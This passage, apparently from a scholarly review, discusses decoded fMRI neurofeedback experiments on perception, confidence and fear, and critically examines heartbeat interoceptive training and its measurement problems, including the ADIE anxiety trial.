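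The disc shows only an overall score, not which voxels were too active or too quiet. Because the score depends only on the weighted sum, many different patterns produce the same score. Activating the whole region more strongly doesn't help, because the decoder's positive and negative weights were about equally common and the effects would largely cancel out.

### What changed, and what trainees could say about it

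During the first thirty attempts the trainees' likelihoods were at chance, but by the end of the first day they were significantly above it. Before and after the training, the researchers also tested how well the trainees could recognise the three tilts in noisy images. Sensitivity (d′) rose significantly only for the trained tilt, and only at one of the four noise levels. Six other people who took only the two tests did not improve.

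Those six had no sham feedback, so they are a weak comparison for people who spent a week or more in a scanner hoping for a bonus. The untrained tilts are a better comparison, because practice, motivation or the feeling of having been trained should have improved all three tilts. Shibata and colleagues also found that people who produced the pattern more strongly improved more. The correlation was 0.87 with the likelihoods summed over all attempts, but that sum also depends on whether a person trained for five days or ten. With the average likelihood, it was 0.74 and still significant.

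After the final test, the researchers asked people what they thought the disc's size meant, and no one's answer was close. The researchers then explained that it had stood for one of the three tilts and asked each person to pick the one they had trained on. The choices were indistinguishable from guessing. The test statistic that Shibata and colleagues report is possible only if the ten people split four, three and three among the tilts, so at most four picked the right one.

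Asking ten people one question once is not a sensitive test, because at least seven would have had to answer correctly for the result to be significant. If five trainees had known their tilt and the other five had guessed, the test would have missed it nearly half the time. Still, at most four answered correctly, which is what one would expect if nobody knew.

### Changing how sure people are

Confidence is a more revealing target because a confidence rating is already a judgement about oneself. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, scanned 17 people while they judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They kept the task hard enough that people were right about 77 per cent of the time. They built decoders that distinguished high from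 low confidence using activity in several frontal and parietal regions.

Ten of the 17 participants went on to the training. The others did not return, or their confidence was too hard to decode. Each of the ten trained for two days towards the high-confidence pattern and two days towards the low-confidence one, at least a week apart. Some started with high and others with low. As before, they tried to enlarge a disc for money and didn't know what its size measured.

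Confidence moved in the intended direction after 16 of the 20 courses of training, which would happen by chance about six times in a thousand. In the first week, training towards high confidence raised ratings by nearly 0.4 points on the four-point scale. The evidence that training can lower confidence is weaker. Confidence fell in seven of the ten people, which would happen by chance about one time in six. The decrease was significant only on a one-sided test, and only after the researchers scaled up the results from the second week, when both kinds of training worked less well.

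The training made people more or less confident in their answers about the dots without changing their accuracy. Confidence rose mostly on wrong answers, and after high-confidence training a measure of metacognitive sensitivity (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) went down. This suggests that the feedback made people's judgements about themselves less accurate, though the finding is tentative because the difference between the two kinds of training on this measure was not significant. People did not know that anything had been done to their judgements.

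Cortese and colleagues consider the objection that the training changed only how people reported their confidence, not the confidence itself. They think this is nearly impossible to refute, since any measure of confidence depends on some kind of report. They answer that the buttons for each rating changed from trial to trial, so people can't have learned to press a particular one, and that a general tendency to give higher ratings would not have lowered metacognitive sensitivity. They add that people who don't know which way they are being pushed have no reason to adjust their ratings to suit the experimenter. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trained towards high or low confidence first, five were right, four were wrong, and the tenth answer didn't count.

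Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016) applied the method to fear in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*. Pairing a frightening thing with a reward is a known way to weaken the fear, but it requires people to face what frightens them. Koizumi and colleagues instead rewarded the brain pattern for it. According to *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (2019), they first taught people to fear two stimuli, then asked them to regulate their brain activity "somehow". People received large rewards whenever they produced the pattern for one of the two stimuli, but they were not told this. When that stimulus appeared again after the training, their bodily fear response to it was significantly smaller.

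This is difficult to use as a treatment because the decoder has to learn the pattern from scans of patients looking at the thing they fear. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suggested working out the pattern from other people's brains instead. ATR (2016) cautioned in its press release that any clinical use should wait for more basic research. Other researchers have applied feedback to preferences. *Neurofeedback*, an article on the technique's potential for abuse, describes an experiment that made some people like certain neutral faces more and others like them less, with no effect on faces outside the training.

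To test awareness, researchers in the tilt and confidence experiments asked trainees at the end about the purpose of the training. A trainee who answered wrongly could still have felt, just before a large disc appeared, that the attempt had gone well. That feeling would be a better candidate for introspective access than knowing the purpose, which she could have learned by reading the protocol. To look for it, experimenters have to ask people to predict the feedback before they see it. Muñoz-Moldes, Tursic and colleagues later did this with a different brain signal in *Online self-evaluation of fMRI-based neurofeedback performance* (2024).

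### Training that people took for something else

In all these experiments people knew that the reward depended on their brains and tried hard to earn it. In *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity* (Ramot, Grossman and colleagues, 2016), participants did neither. They lay in a scanner and heard pleasant or unpleasant sounds. The researchers said they were studying reactions to these sounds and led participants to believe that the sounds came at random. The sounds actually depended on the difference in activity between two visual areas, each of which responds to a particular category of things people see.

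The participants had no task to perform, yet the training changed their functional connectivity, a measure of how closely the activity of different brain areas rises and falls together. *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback* describes a follow-up in which participants, some of them patients, did get feedback but no strategy or explanation of the task. The connections between the targeted networks changed in 15 of 17 people, and the change had not faded in those the researchers retested up to a year later.

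These results make it hard to argue that a person must be aware of a brain state before feedback can change it, as awareness theory claimed for bodily responses. They are less informative about skill, because nobody asked Ramot's participants to produce the activity on request. The experiment changed the participants' habitual brain activity but did not test whether they could control it.

### What the trainee knows

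Researchers often call both kinds of experiment "implicit" neurofeedback. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans object that the word covers very different situations. They replace the division into explicit and implicit with four types of training, distinguished by whether the trainee is trying to influence the feedback, whether she knows that it comes from her brain, and whether anyone has given her an idea of what to do.

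| Type | Tries to influence the feedback | Knows it comes from her brain | Has a suggested strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active overt cued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raising a bar on a screen by imagining a hand movement |
| Active overt uncued | Yes | Yes | No | Decoded neurofeedback with a disc |
| Active covert | Yes | No | No | Trying to reveal a picture puzzle that fills in when the brain activity is right |
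| Passive covert | No | No | No | The sounds in the experiment by Ramot and colleagues |

Decoded neurofeedback therefore differs from ordinary neurofeedback in only one of the three respects. The trainees have a goal and a financial reason to pursue it, and they know that their brains control the disc. Sitaram and colleagues likewise place the method between implicit and explicit training. In 2020 Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans knew of only one human experiment, Ramot's, that belonged in the passive covert row.

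Those who regard neurofeedback as unconscious learning point out that trainees describe their strategies inconsistently, that some do better without the strategy they were given, and that rats and cats can learn the same kind of thing. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans reply that a trainee may use a conscious strategy and not mention it in a questionnaire at the end. They argue that comparing neurofeedback with learning a movement also gives this view little support, because conscious processes dominate the early stages of learning a movement. They add that a review of experiments on human fear learning found no evidence that people come to fear a signal without knowing what it predicts.

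This is a strong objection to the claim that the learning was unconscious, but it gives much less support to the claim that trainees gained access to the state. A trainee who finds that humming a tune in her head makes the disc grow has learned consciously and on purpose. Like Lacroix's heart-rate trainees, however, she has learned only what works, and does not know that the disc was measuring a tilt.

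### Whether anyone could learn a pattern in a day

In 2016 T. Huang published a comment on the tilt experiment that questioned whether such learning was possible. If each of 239 voxels can go either up or down, there are 2²³⁹ combinations, or more than 8 × 10⁷¹. Huang argued that a brain searching these patterns at random could not find a rewarded one in the hundred or so attempts that people had apparently needed. This problem, known as the "curse of dimensionality", also affects programs that learn by trial and error.

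Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"*, replied that the voxels do not vary independently. They searched the scans for combinations of voxels that tended to change together. The ten most important combinations accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in activity during training, compared with about 4 per cent if the 239 voxels had been independent. Ten combinations taken from the earlier scans, when people were looking at real stripes, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation during training, when no stripes were shown. So the brain was already producing patterns much like those that stripes produce, and the reward only had to make one of them more frequent.

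Some of the evidence in the reply is weaker than this. Shibata and colleagues say that the training's success proves that the search was small, which assumes what Huang doubted. The comparison with 239 independent voxels also favours their case, since neighbouring voxels share a blood supply and would vary together to some extent whatever the neurons were doing. But other work supports the main idea. Sitaram and colleagues describe monkeys that steer a cursor with recorded activity from their neurons. The monkeys learn a new way of steering quickly if it uses patterns that their neurons already produce, and usually need several days if it doesn't.

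Huang also doubted that the improvement came from changes within V1 and V2, and suggested that it might have come from their connections with later areas, such as V3 and V4. Shibata and colleagues answered that the patterns in later areas explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the target likelihood from one attempt to the next, although those areas did carry information about tilt when people looked at real stripes. Finally, Huang noted that a voxel contains many neurons, so quite different neural states could produce the same disc. The main reply is that people's vision improved, which suggests that the training reached whatever neurons they use to see tilts.

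How the learning happens matters more for introspective access than where it happens. If reward makes an existing pattern more common, the trainee doesn't need to find or recognise the pattern, or know anything about it. Her brain already produces it now and then, and does so more often when she is paid for it. That would explain why people could control the pattern but say nothing useful about it.

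The studies also have limitations unrelated to Huang's argument. The tilt and confidence experiments trained ten people each. ATR ran both, as well as the fear experiment, so confirmation by laboratories with no stake in the method would be valuable. In the confidence experiment, the researchers also chose trainees partly by how well the decoder worked on them. This was reasonable, because a decoder that can't detect someone's confidence can't be used to train it, but it makes the success rate a poor guide to how well the training would work for people in general. Many people also fail to learn ordinary neurofeedback, according to Sitaram and colleagues.

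### Choosing by a hidden brain state

In *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020) let the brain pattern vary on its own and rewarded people for actions that matched it, whereas the experiments described above rewarded people for producing a pattern.

The researchers first built a decoder for each of 18 people, using brain scans taken while they watched dots that really moved left or right. The decoder used activity in the visual cortex for half the group and in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, for the other half. It classified the direction correctly about 70 per cent of the time in the visual group and 66 per cent in the prefrontal group.

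About a week later the participants played a gambling game. In each round they looked at a blank screen for six seconds and then at randomly moving dots for eight seconds. They said whether the dots seemed to be going left or right, rated their confidence, and chose between two options, A and B. One option had an 80 per cent chance of paying 30 yen (about 25 cents) and the other a 20 per cent chance. The better option depended on how the decoder had classified the participant's brain activity during the blank screen. For example, A might be better when the activity looked more like "left", and B when it looked more like "right". The participants knew only that they should try to find out how to win.

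Participants picked the better option 52.4 per cent of the time in the first session, which was not significantly above chance, and 53.9 per cent in the second, which was. The second result amounts to about five more good choices than a guesser would make over a session's roughly 130 rounds, or a d′ of only about 0.2 for someone with no preference between the options. The two sessions did not differ significantly, so the evidence that people were still improving is weak.

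The most serious of the simpler explanations for this small effect is a lopsided decoder. For most participants the decoder classified one state more often than the other, and for 17 of the 18 it favoured the same state in both sessions. A participant who noticed only that A had often been rewarded, and so chose it more, would beat 50 per cent without any information about her brain. Cortese and colleagues found that people with more lopsided decoders did not choose better, though 18 people are too few to rule out a modest connection. They also fitted two learning models to the choices. One tracked only which option had been rewarded, while the other also used the hidden state, imperfectly. The second model fitted better for only nine people in the first session, but for 14 in the second. Repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss could explain the first session but not the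 second.

If the effect is real, this is the closest anyone in these experiments came to trained detection of a decoded pattern. The game has the same structure as Kamiya's bell experiment. The person's brain is in one of two states that she did not choose, she gives one of two answers, and she then gets feedback on whether she was right, though it is accurate only four times out of five. She isn't trying to produce the state, so she can't work out the answer by remembering what she just did, as people could when they detected alpha after learning to control it. The researchers also read her brain activity before the dots appeared, so nothing she saw in them could have determined the state.

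But a participant who chose A was judging the gamble, not her own mind, even if the state of her brain caused that judgement. Kamiya's subjects at least knew that they were trying to describe their own state when they answered "A". The gamblers were closer to Hefferline and Perera's subject, who responded to his thumb twitches believing they were tones.

Controlling a brain state, using it and reporting it are therefore three different abilities. The trainees in the tilt experiment could produce a pattern they couldn't name, and the gamblers could apparently use a state they didn't know they were in. Evidence that feedback has produced introspective access has to come from what people say about their states, because they could produce or use those states without such access.

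The gambling experiment has two results relevant to whether people could report the hidden brain state, and one is favourable. From the second session, people chose better when they were more confident about the direction of the dots, by about five percentage points for each step on the four-point confidence scale. They were also more confident when the decoder's classification was more clear-cut. New participants who played the same sequences of rounds, with no connection to their own brains, showed no link between confidence and good choices. Cortese and colleagues suggest that metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, helps the brain find the hidden state. They acknowledge that they didn't manipulate confidence, and that confidence might only reflect that the brain had already found the state. Alertness is another possible explanation, since it could both raise people's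 confidence and make their brain activity easier to classify.

People's answers about the dots matched the decoder no better than chance, even in the second session. The researchers take this, along with questionnaires in which participants showed no knowledge of the rule, as evidence that the state was unconscious. But the answers can't be fairly compared with the gambling, because the question was about the dots rather than their brain state, and participants were neither paid for correct answers nor told whether they were correct. Cortese and colleagues think this probably explains why the gambling went better. People whose answers about the dots matched the decoder better also tended to gamble better, though the trend was not statistically significant. A fairer test would tell people that their brains were in one of two states, ask them to name the state in each round, and give them the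 same feedback on their answer as on their bet.

Over the first half of a third session, the researchers gradually made the dots move in the direction that the decoder had read from the participant's brain. People now chose the better option about 71 per cent of the time, and 16 of the 18 worked out the rule and could state it. Because the brain state was now visible on the screen, they could report it without introspection.

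## Heartbeat training as a therapy, and what it trains, 2009 to 2025

The researchers in Kyoto avoided telling their trainees what they were learning, but therapists who train people to feel their heartbeats want patients to notice and understand what their hearts are doing. These therapists are mainly interested in anxiety, which, according to Adams and colleagues (2022), many people regard as the prototypical disorder of interoception. Someone who misjudges her own heart may mistake a harmless change in it for a sign of danger.

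Patients can say whether they feel less anxious, but it is harder to find out whether they have become better at feeling their hearts, partly because people can sense a heartbeat by more than one route.

### Feeling the heart through the skin

Many neuroscientists had thought that people feel their hearts only through a network that includes the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front. In *The pathways of interoceptive awareness*, Khalsa, Rudrauf and colleagues (2009) tested this on a man known as Roger, who had extensive damage to both areas. They injected him and eleven healthy men with isoproterenol, a drug that speeds up the heart, and asked them to turn a dial to show how strongly they felt it beat. Roger turned the dial further at higher doses, as the healthy men did, although Medical Xpress (2009) reports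 that he reacted later than they did.

The researchers suspected that Roger was feeling his heart through his skin, as it beat against his chest wall and as the pulse stretched the skin over his blood vessels. They applied lidocaine, an anaesthetic, to the spot where people had felt the beat most strongly, then repeated the injections. Roger no longer moved the dial. The healthy men, whose skin was just as numb, still felt their hearts speed up.

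There seem to be two routes to feeling the heartbeat, the skin and the network that Roger had lost, and either is enough when the heart is pounding. Roger had only the first, and he stopped feeling his heart when the researchers numbed his skin. The healthy men were probably using the network. They might instead have felt a pulse somewhere the anaesthetic didn't reach, such as the neck, but Roger's neck wasn't numb either, and it didn't help him.

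This evidence comes from one patient given a drug. At rest, the heart strikes the chest wall less forcefully than it does under the drug, so sensation from the skin may not be enough to detect the heartbeat. *Disentangling interoception* describes a patient with a stroke in the right insula who was poor at detecting heartbeats but processed external signals normally. A second patient, whose stroke had damaged connections beneath the cortex but spared the insula, could detect heartbeats normally. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If the heart of the patient with the insula stroke was beating at its ordinary strength, the thump on the chest may have been too faint to make up for the damage.

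Roger felt his heartbeat through touch, as he would feel a phone buzzing in his shirt pocket. A doctor with a hand on his chest could have felt the same beat in much the same way, so this route gave him little information that other people couldn't get. The route through the insula is a better candidate for privileged access, and feedback training could improve either route. Murphy and Bird (2025), in *How Might Interoceptive Accuracy Training Work?*, suggest that if training does sharpen perception, it may do so by teaching people to attend to the tactile quality of the beat, as someone looking for a red coat attends to colour. They add that some researchers would not count this as interoception.

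### The counting score

Most of the training studies since 2014 measure success with the heartbeat counting task, which Ring and Brener (2018) trace to work published in 1978 and 1981. The participant counts her heartbeats silently between two signals, without taking her pulse, while an electrocardiogram records them. Her score is

score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats

and researchers average it over several periods, usually of less than a minute each. A perfect count scores 1 and a count of zero scores 0.

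The score can be much higher for someone who feels no heartbeats than for someone who feels half of them. Suppose a woman feels none, but believes that her heart beats 70 times a minute and can judge a minute accurately. If the electrocardiogram records 72 beats, she scores 1 − 2/72, or 0.97. A second woman with the same heart rate feels every other beat and, as instructed, reports only the 36 she felt. She scores 0.50.

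People usually report too few beats. In one experiment in *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* (2026), the average counting score was 0.69, which is the score of someone whose heart beats 72 times in a minute and who reports 50. That person could raise the score just by learning that hearts tend to beat faster than she thought. In the same experiment, people who estimated higher heart rates on a separate task also had higher counting scores. The correlation was modest (0.26), but one would expect it if people based their counts partly on their beliefs about heart rate. In the other experiment, which used instructions adapted to discourage guessing, scores were lower and this correlation did not appear.

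Expectations can also change the count. When Parrotta, Bach and colleagues had people tap along with their heartbeats or count them, those who expected a threat reported more beats than their hearts had made. Fear could therefore improve the score of someone who would otherwise have counted too few beats, which is a problem for researchers who want to use the score to study anxiety.

### What people learn from hearing or seeing their heartbeats

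Heartbeat feedback shows a trainee when each beat happens, which might help her find the sensation that goes with it, and also how fast her heart is beating. In 2015, Ring, Brener and colleagues separated these two kinds of information by giving people either immediate feedback, which marked each contraction of the heart, or delayed feedback, which came too late to mark it. Both gave accurate information about heart rate. Before and after the feedback, participants counted their heartbeats in different postures and after exercise.

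Counting improved by similar amounts with immediate and delayed feedback. If people had been learning to find the beat among their sensations, immediate feedback should have helped more. Ring and his colleagues concluded that the feedback had changed what people knew or believed about their heart rates, and that the counting task is not a valid test of heartbeat perception. A delayed signal keeps pace with the heart, so a person could in principle use it to work out when to expect a beat, but it would be odd if this helped as much as a signal on the beat itself.

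This experiment casts more doubt on the counting test than on training. The change in people's beliefs could easily have hidden any small improvement in perception from immediate feedback. But the finding does mean that a higher counting score after feedback is very weak evidence that anyone feels their heart better.

In a study without training, *Reduction of auditory input improves performance on the heartbeat tracking task* (2019), Todd, Hina and Aspell had 50 people count their heartbeats with and without ear protectors. The researchers varied the order because people might do better the second time through practice alone. People scored significantly higher with the ear protectors on, and those with the lowest initial scores gained the most. They also said they could hear their hearts better with the protectors on, and people whose hearts were more audible counted more accurately.

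The wearers also reported concentrating better and being less distracted, which could have improved their counting even if they had been counting seconds instead of heartbeats. But the obvious explanation for the improvement is that they heard their heartbeats rather than felt them, and the researchers accept that this makes ear protectors unsuitable for testing whether better interoception has further effects. Wearing the ear protectors first did not help people count better without them afterwards, so hearing the beat had apparently not taught them to feel it.

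### The trial with autistic adults

Quadt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2021) report the largest test of heartbeat training as a treatment in *Interoceptive training to target anxiety in autistic adults (ADIE)*. Their therapy, Aligning Dimensions of Interoceptive Experience, assumes that anxiety goes with a mismatch between how well people detect signals from their bodies and how well they think they do. Feedback could reduce the mismatch in two ways. A trainee might get better at detecting her heartbeat, or she might learn that she detects it badly and stop trusting the alarm signals she thought came from it. Both would improve her self-knowledge, but only the first would give her access to her heart.

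Between July 2017 and December 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 121 autistic adults to six sessions of either ADIE or a comparison therapy. The ADIE group did two heartbeat tasks, learned how well they had done, and briefly made their hearts work harder through physical activity. The comparison group practised recognising emotions from tone of voice. The staff who measured the outcomes did not know which therapy each person had received.

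The main outcome was trait anxiety, or how anxious a person generally is, measured by questionnaire three months after the therapy. Scores were 3.23 points lower in the ADIE group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 5.29), a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. By the trial's criteria, 31 per cent of the ADIE group recovered, compared with 16 per cent of the others, which is about one extra recovery for every seven people treated.

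Only 61 of the 121 people provided data at that point, 36 from the ADIE group and 25 from the comparison group. Quadt and colleagues used multiple imputation, which estimates each missing score several times from the information that people did provide. The method works if that information accounts for why people dropped out. If people left because the therapy had disappointed them, and their earlier answers did not reflect this, the estimates would be too favourable. The comparison group lost more people, so this error could have made ADIE look less effective than it was, but the remaining scores are not enough to tell whether it did.

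Expectation is another difficulty, because the participants rated their own anxiety and knew what they had practised. Someone who spent six sessions working on her own heartbeat has more reason to expect relief from anxiety than someone who listened to recorded voices.

The researchers also changed the hypothesis in the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Aligning Dimensions of Interoceptive Experience (ADIE) to prevent development of anxiety disorders*, in January 2021, a year after the last participant had joined. They had originally predicted that the training would reduce trait anxiety and prevent anxiety disorders. The new version leaves out prevention and adds the explanation that a smaller mismatch reduces anxiety by helping people regulate, predict and interpret signals from their bodies. Both versions include trait anxiety, so the main result still tests the original prediction. The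 explanation has less support because the researchers added it after they had finished recruiting.

Murphy and Bird call the trial's results ambiguous about interoception. ADIE included educational and therapeutic material, which could have made heartbeats less alarming without improving people's ability to feel them.

### Shorter programmes, 2014 to 2025

Most other researchers have trained people for a single session of about twenty minutes, using a procedure that Schaefer and colleagues introduced in 2014. The trainee presses a button after her second, third or fourth heartbeat. For 24 trials, a heart symbol on the screen pulses 200 milliseconds after each of her heartbeats, and for the next 24 there is no symbol. After each press, she sees a tick or a cross. She completes all 48 trials three times.

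Schaefer and colleagues tried the procedure on patients with somatoform disorders, whose bodily symptoms have no clear medical explanation. According to *The Effects of a 3-Week Heartbeat Perception Training on Interoceptive Abilities*, these patients improved no more than patients on a waiting list. In 2019, Meyerholz and colleagues reported that healthy people's counting scores rose by 1.21 standard deviations, a very large effect. They improved more than people who had mindfulness practice, a wait or feedback unrelated to their own hearts. But unrelated feedback can give people the wrong idea of their heart rate, so this comparison doesn't separate feeling the beat from knowing the rate, which Ring's delayed feedback did. Schenk and colleagues (2020) found an improvement in people who went through a stressful cold test after the training. It was largest in those whose blood pressure rose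 most, so their hearts may simply have been easier to feel.

Rominger and colleagues repeated the Meyerholz training but replaced the counting task with the discrimination task, in which participants judge whether tones are in time with their heartbeat. They randomly assigned 93 people to the training, slow breathing or a nature documentary. The trainees improved at the exercise itself, from 55 per cent correct presses in the first block to 66 per cent in the last. However, they relied heavily on the symbol, getting 76 per cent right with it and 45 per cent without it. Someone with a heart rate of 73 beats a minute who pressed at a random moment during the correct beat would be right about 30 per cent of the time, because the scoring allowed a quarter of a second out of the 0.82 seconds between beats. Trainees could also learn from the ticks and crosses how long to wait for two, three or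 four beats.

None of this carried over to the discrimination task. The trained group's sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.12, from 0.37 to 0.49, while the people who had watched the documentary gained 0.16. Rominger and colleagues calculate that a result like theirs would be more than 20 million times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had the very large effect that Meyerholz reported. That rules out the large effect, at least on this task. A small effect is still possible, since the change in the trained group could plausibly have been anything from a slight loss to a gain of half a standard deviation. The researchers also call a Bayes factor of 0.26 strong support for no effect, but it means only that the results were about four times as likely without an effect as with one.

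Confidence ratings showed the same pattern. All participants rated how sure they were of each answer, and after the session their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than before. But the film group improved almost as much as the trained group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Doing the task twice was probably enough to produce the improvement.

*The Effects of a 3-Week Heartbeat Perception Training on Interoceptive Abilities* is one of the few studies that have followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to either one training session a week for three weeks or films about architecture, and tested them with the counting task. After the first session, the trained group's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.78, while the film group's fell from 0.63 to 0.58. But when people came back for their next sessions, and a week after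 the final one, the trained group had not improved significantly faster than the film group. With only 39 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a lasting gain of moderate size. The trainees' confidence in their counts also hardly changed after the first session, though one might expect it to rise if they had started to feel beats they had been missing.

*Interoceptive training enhances emotional awareness and body image perception*, a 2025 preprint, reports that five days of biofeedback training improved heartbeat detection compared with a control group. Trainees also scored higher on two parts of a questionnaire, one about noticing negative emotional states and one about not distracting themselves from unpleasant sensations. The preprint presents this as evidence that training refines awareness of internal states. But people who have spent five days attending to their bodies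 may well say they notice more even if they don't, so the questionnaire can't show whether their perception changed.

### Seven reasons for a better score

Murphy and Bird list seven ways training could raise a person's score on a heartbeat test, only one of which is clearly an improvement in perception.

| Why the score rises | What has happened to the trainee | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | She feels heartbeats that she could not feel before | Rule out the other six |
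| Recognition | She could feel them already, and learns which sensation is her heart | See whether facts about heartbeats help as much as training |
| A stronger signal | She learns to hold her breath or tense her muscles | Record heart activity and blood pressure |
| Learning the test | She learns which tones the experimenter counts as "in time" | Use a test that allows for differences in when people feel the beat |
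| Knowing the rate | She learns her heart rate and reports it | Use a test that this knowledge can't help with |
| Other skills | She gets better at switching or sustaining attention, or at matching two senses | Give her an equivalent task that doesn't involve the heart |
| Less stress | Attending to her heart no longer upsets her | Compare with people who attend to their hearts without feedback |

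Knapp and colleagues found in 1997 that almost a quarter of the variation between people in heartbeat detection was associated with their ability to judge whether external stimuli, such as lights and tones, happened at the same time. A training programme that improved this general skill would raise heartbeat scores even if people's hearts felt the same to them as before.

A slower heartbeat can also raise the score directly. Murphy and Bird give the extreme case of someone so anxious that her heart beats 200 times a minute. Her beats are 300 milliseconds apart, so a tone 200 milliseconds after one beat and a tone 500 milliseconds after it fall at the same point in the cycle, and she can't tell them apart. The effect on counting scores is smaller but occurs at ordinary heart rates. In the trial by Rominger and colleagues, the trained group's average heart rate fell from 73 to about 69.5 beats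 a minute during the visit. With that drop, the counting score of someone who reported 50 beats a minute both times would have risen from 0.68 to 0.72 just because her heart slowed while she sat still.

Learning to strengthen the signal is harder to classify. If all that matters is whether a person can feel her heart when she wants to, then holding her breath until her heart thumps counts as an achievement. Murphy and Bird compare this to a short-sighted person learning to move closer to things, whereas better perception would be like getting glasses.

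The second explanation, recognition, is the hardest to tell from the first, because in both cases the trainee ends up knowing which sensation is her heart and passes the test honestly. Murphy and Bird suggest that if she could feel the beats all along, telling her how often they come and how long they last should be enough for her to recognise them, but would not help someone who felt nothing. They also propose a memory test, in which the experimenter plays high tones at one delay after the heartbeat and low tones at the other. Someone who doesn't know which sensation is her heart will guess which tones matched it. If she then learns to recognise it, she may be able to say, looking back, that the high tones came with that sensation. She could do this only if she had felt the beats at the time.

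Recognising a sensation as a heartbeat matters more for introspective access than many accounts of interoception suggest. These accounts separate sensing a signal from knowing which organ it comes from, so they don't count recognition as an improvement in accuracy. But a woman who always felt a flutter in her chest, and can now tell that it is her heartbeat, can make correct judgements about her heart that she could not make before.

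Murphy and Bird propose a trial with five groups to test all this at once. One group trains on a heartbeat task with feedback. The others practise the same task without feedback, train on a matching task without heartbeats, attend to their hearts without a task, or learn facts about heartbeats. Everyone takes two heartbeat tests and two matching control tests, several times before and after, while the researchers monitor their hearts. The researchers would conclude that perception had probably improved only if the feedback group improved more than all the others on both the heartbeat test it practised and the one it didn't, and no change in the heart itself explained the difference.

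The two psychologists favour the Phase Adjustment Task, which they helped to develop, as the heartbeat test. People shift a series of tones until the tones seem to coincide with their heartbeat, and the task measures how consistently they choose the same point. Someone who feels her heart late in the cycle passes as easily as someone who feels it early, which addresses Kluvitse's objection in the 1980s to tests with fixed delays.

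Nobody has run the five-group trial, and it would be expensive. If feedback training were better than each alternative by 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting any given difference. That is nearly 900 people in total, compared with 93 in Rominger's trial and 121 in Quadt's.

### Whether patients benefit, and why

Murphy and Bird want three kinds of evidence for the claim that training reduces anxiety by giving people better access to their hearts. The trainees whose accuracy improves most should also lose the most anxiety. This link should be stronger than the corresponding one for the control task, and it should appear only in the group that had heartbeat feedback. A treatment can work without anyone knowing how, so training that failed these tests could still help patients.

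The preprint *A hierarchical Bayesian model reveals increased precision weighting for afferent cardiac signals*, by Suksasilp and colleagues (2024), comes closest to checking this. The researchers trained people who had milder anxiety than patients with a diagnosed disorder. Their accuracy improved on two heartbeat tasks, and both their passing and general anxiety fell. But the improvement in accuracy, as usually scored, did not explain the fall in anxiety.

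Suksasilp and colleagues found that estimates from a mathematical model fitted to people's answers accounted for the fall in anxiety, while accuracy scores did not. In models of this kind, a person combines what she feels with what she already expects, weighting each by how reliable she thinks it is. If training raised the weight on the sensation from a quarter to a half, she would answer more accurately even though the sensation was no clearer. The researchers estimate that training did increase this weight.

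If that is right, trainees learn to rely on a signal they already had, which is close to what Murphy and Bird call recognition. But the researchers inferred the weight from the same answers that produce the accuracy score, so in the model, someone who had only become better at the task might look like someone who had learned to rely on signals from her heart. A model with several adjustable quantities also gives researchers more chances to find one that correlates with anxiety.

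Trainees' accounts suggest a simpler explanation. Garfinkel, one of the researchers behind ADIE, has presented comments from people who took the training. One says they can now reassure themselves that what they feel is only a physical reaction, and are better at slowing their breathing and heart rate before things get out of hand. Another says they now remember to eat, drink and go to the toilet because they notice the need. The second comment sounds like better access to the body, though to hunger and thirst, which the training did not target. The first is about what a racing heart means and what to do about it. A person could learn from a leaflet that a fast heartbeat is harmless, but might not believe it until she had spent several sessions with her own.

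Evidence from outside the training studies also makes it doubtful that accuracy is what matters. Adams and colleagues combined 55 studies and found no overall relationship between anxiety and heartbeat perception, though results varied considerably between studies. The link may still hold for some people. Garfinkel and colleagues reported in 2016 that autistic adults were more anxious if they paid a lot of attention to their bodies but were poor at detecting their heartbeats, which is the mismatch that ADIE aims to reduce.

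Therapists already use interoceptive exposure, usually as part of cognitive behavioural therapy. The patient deliberately brings on the bodily sensations that frighten her and finds out that nothing terrible happens. Murphy and Bird point out that no one has shown that training people to detect their heartbeats adds anything to this. *Altering Dynamics of Autonomic Processing Therapy (ADAPT) trial*, the plan for a study of anxiety in people with unusually flexible joints, describes a treatment that combines the two, with heartbeat counting and discrimination in five of the sessions. If the patients improve, the researchers will need to work out which part of the treatment was responsible.

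Better detection could do harm. In psychological models of panic, people become frightened when they notice a bodily change and misread it, so someone who notices more changes without learning to interpret them might panic more often. Murphy and Bird consider this a real possibility for training that targets accuracy alone. Quadt and colleagues recorded one adverse event, in which a participant became anxious about their heart after ADIE.

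## Predicting one's own brain activity before the feedback arrives, 2017 to 2025

Someone in heartbeat training can raise her counting score by learning her usual heart rate, without feeling any more beats. People trying to judge their own brain activity can take a similar shortcut, because their last few readings are a good guide to the next one. A few laboratories have used a design that tests how much trainees rely on this shortcut and whether they have any better information to go on.

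In each trial, the trainee performs a mental task for several seconds, such as imagining a movement, while the equipment records her brain activity. She then predicts the reading and, in some experiments, rates her confidence before she sees the actual value. Because she predicts first, she can't just repeat what is on the display, and researchers can compare her prediction with the recording on every trial.

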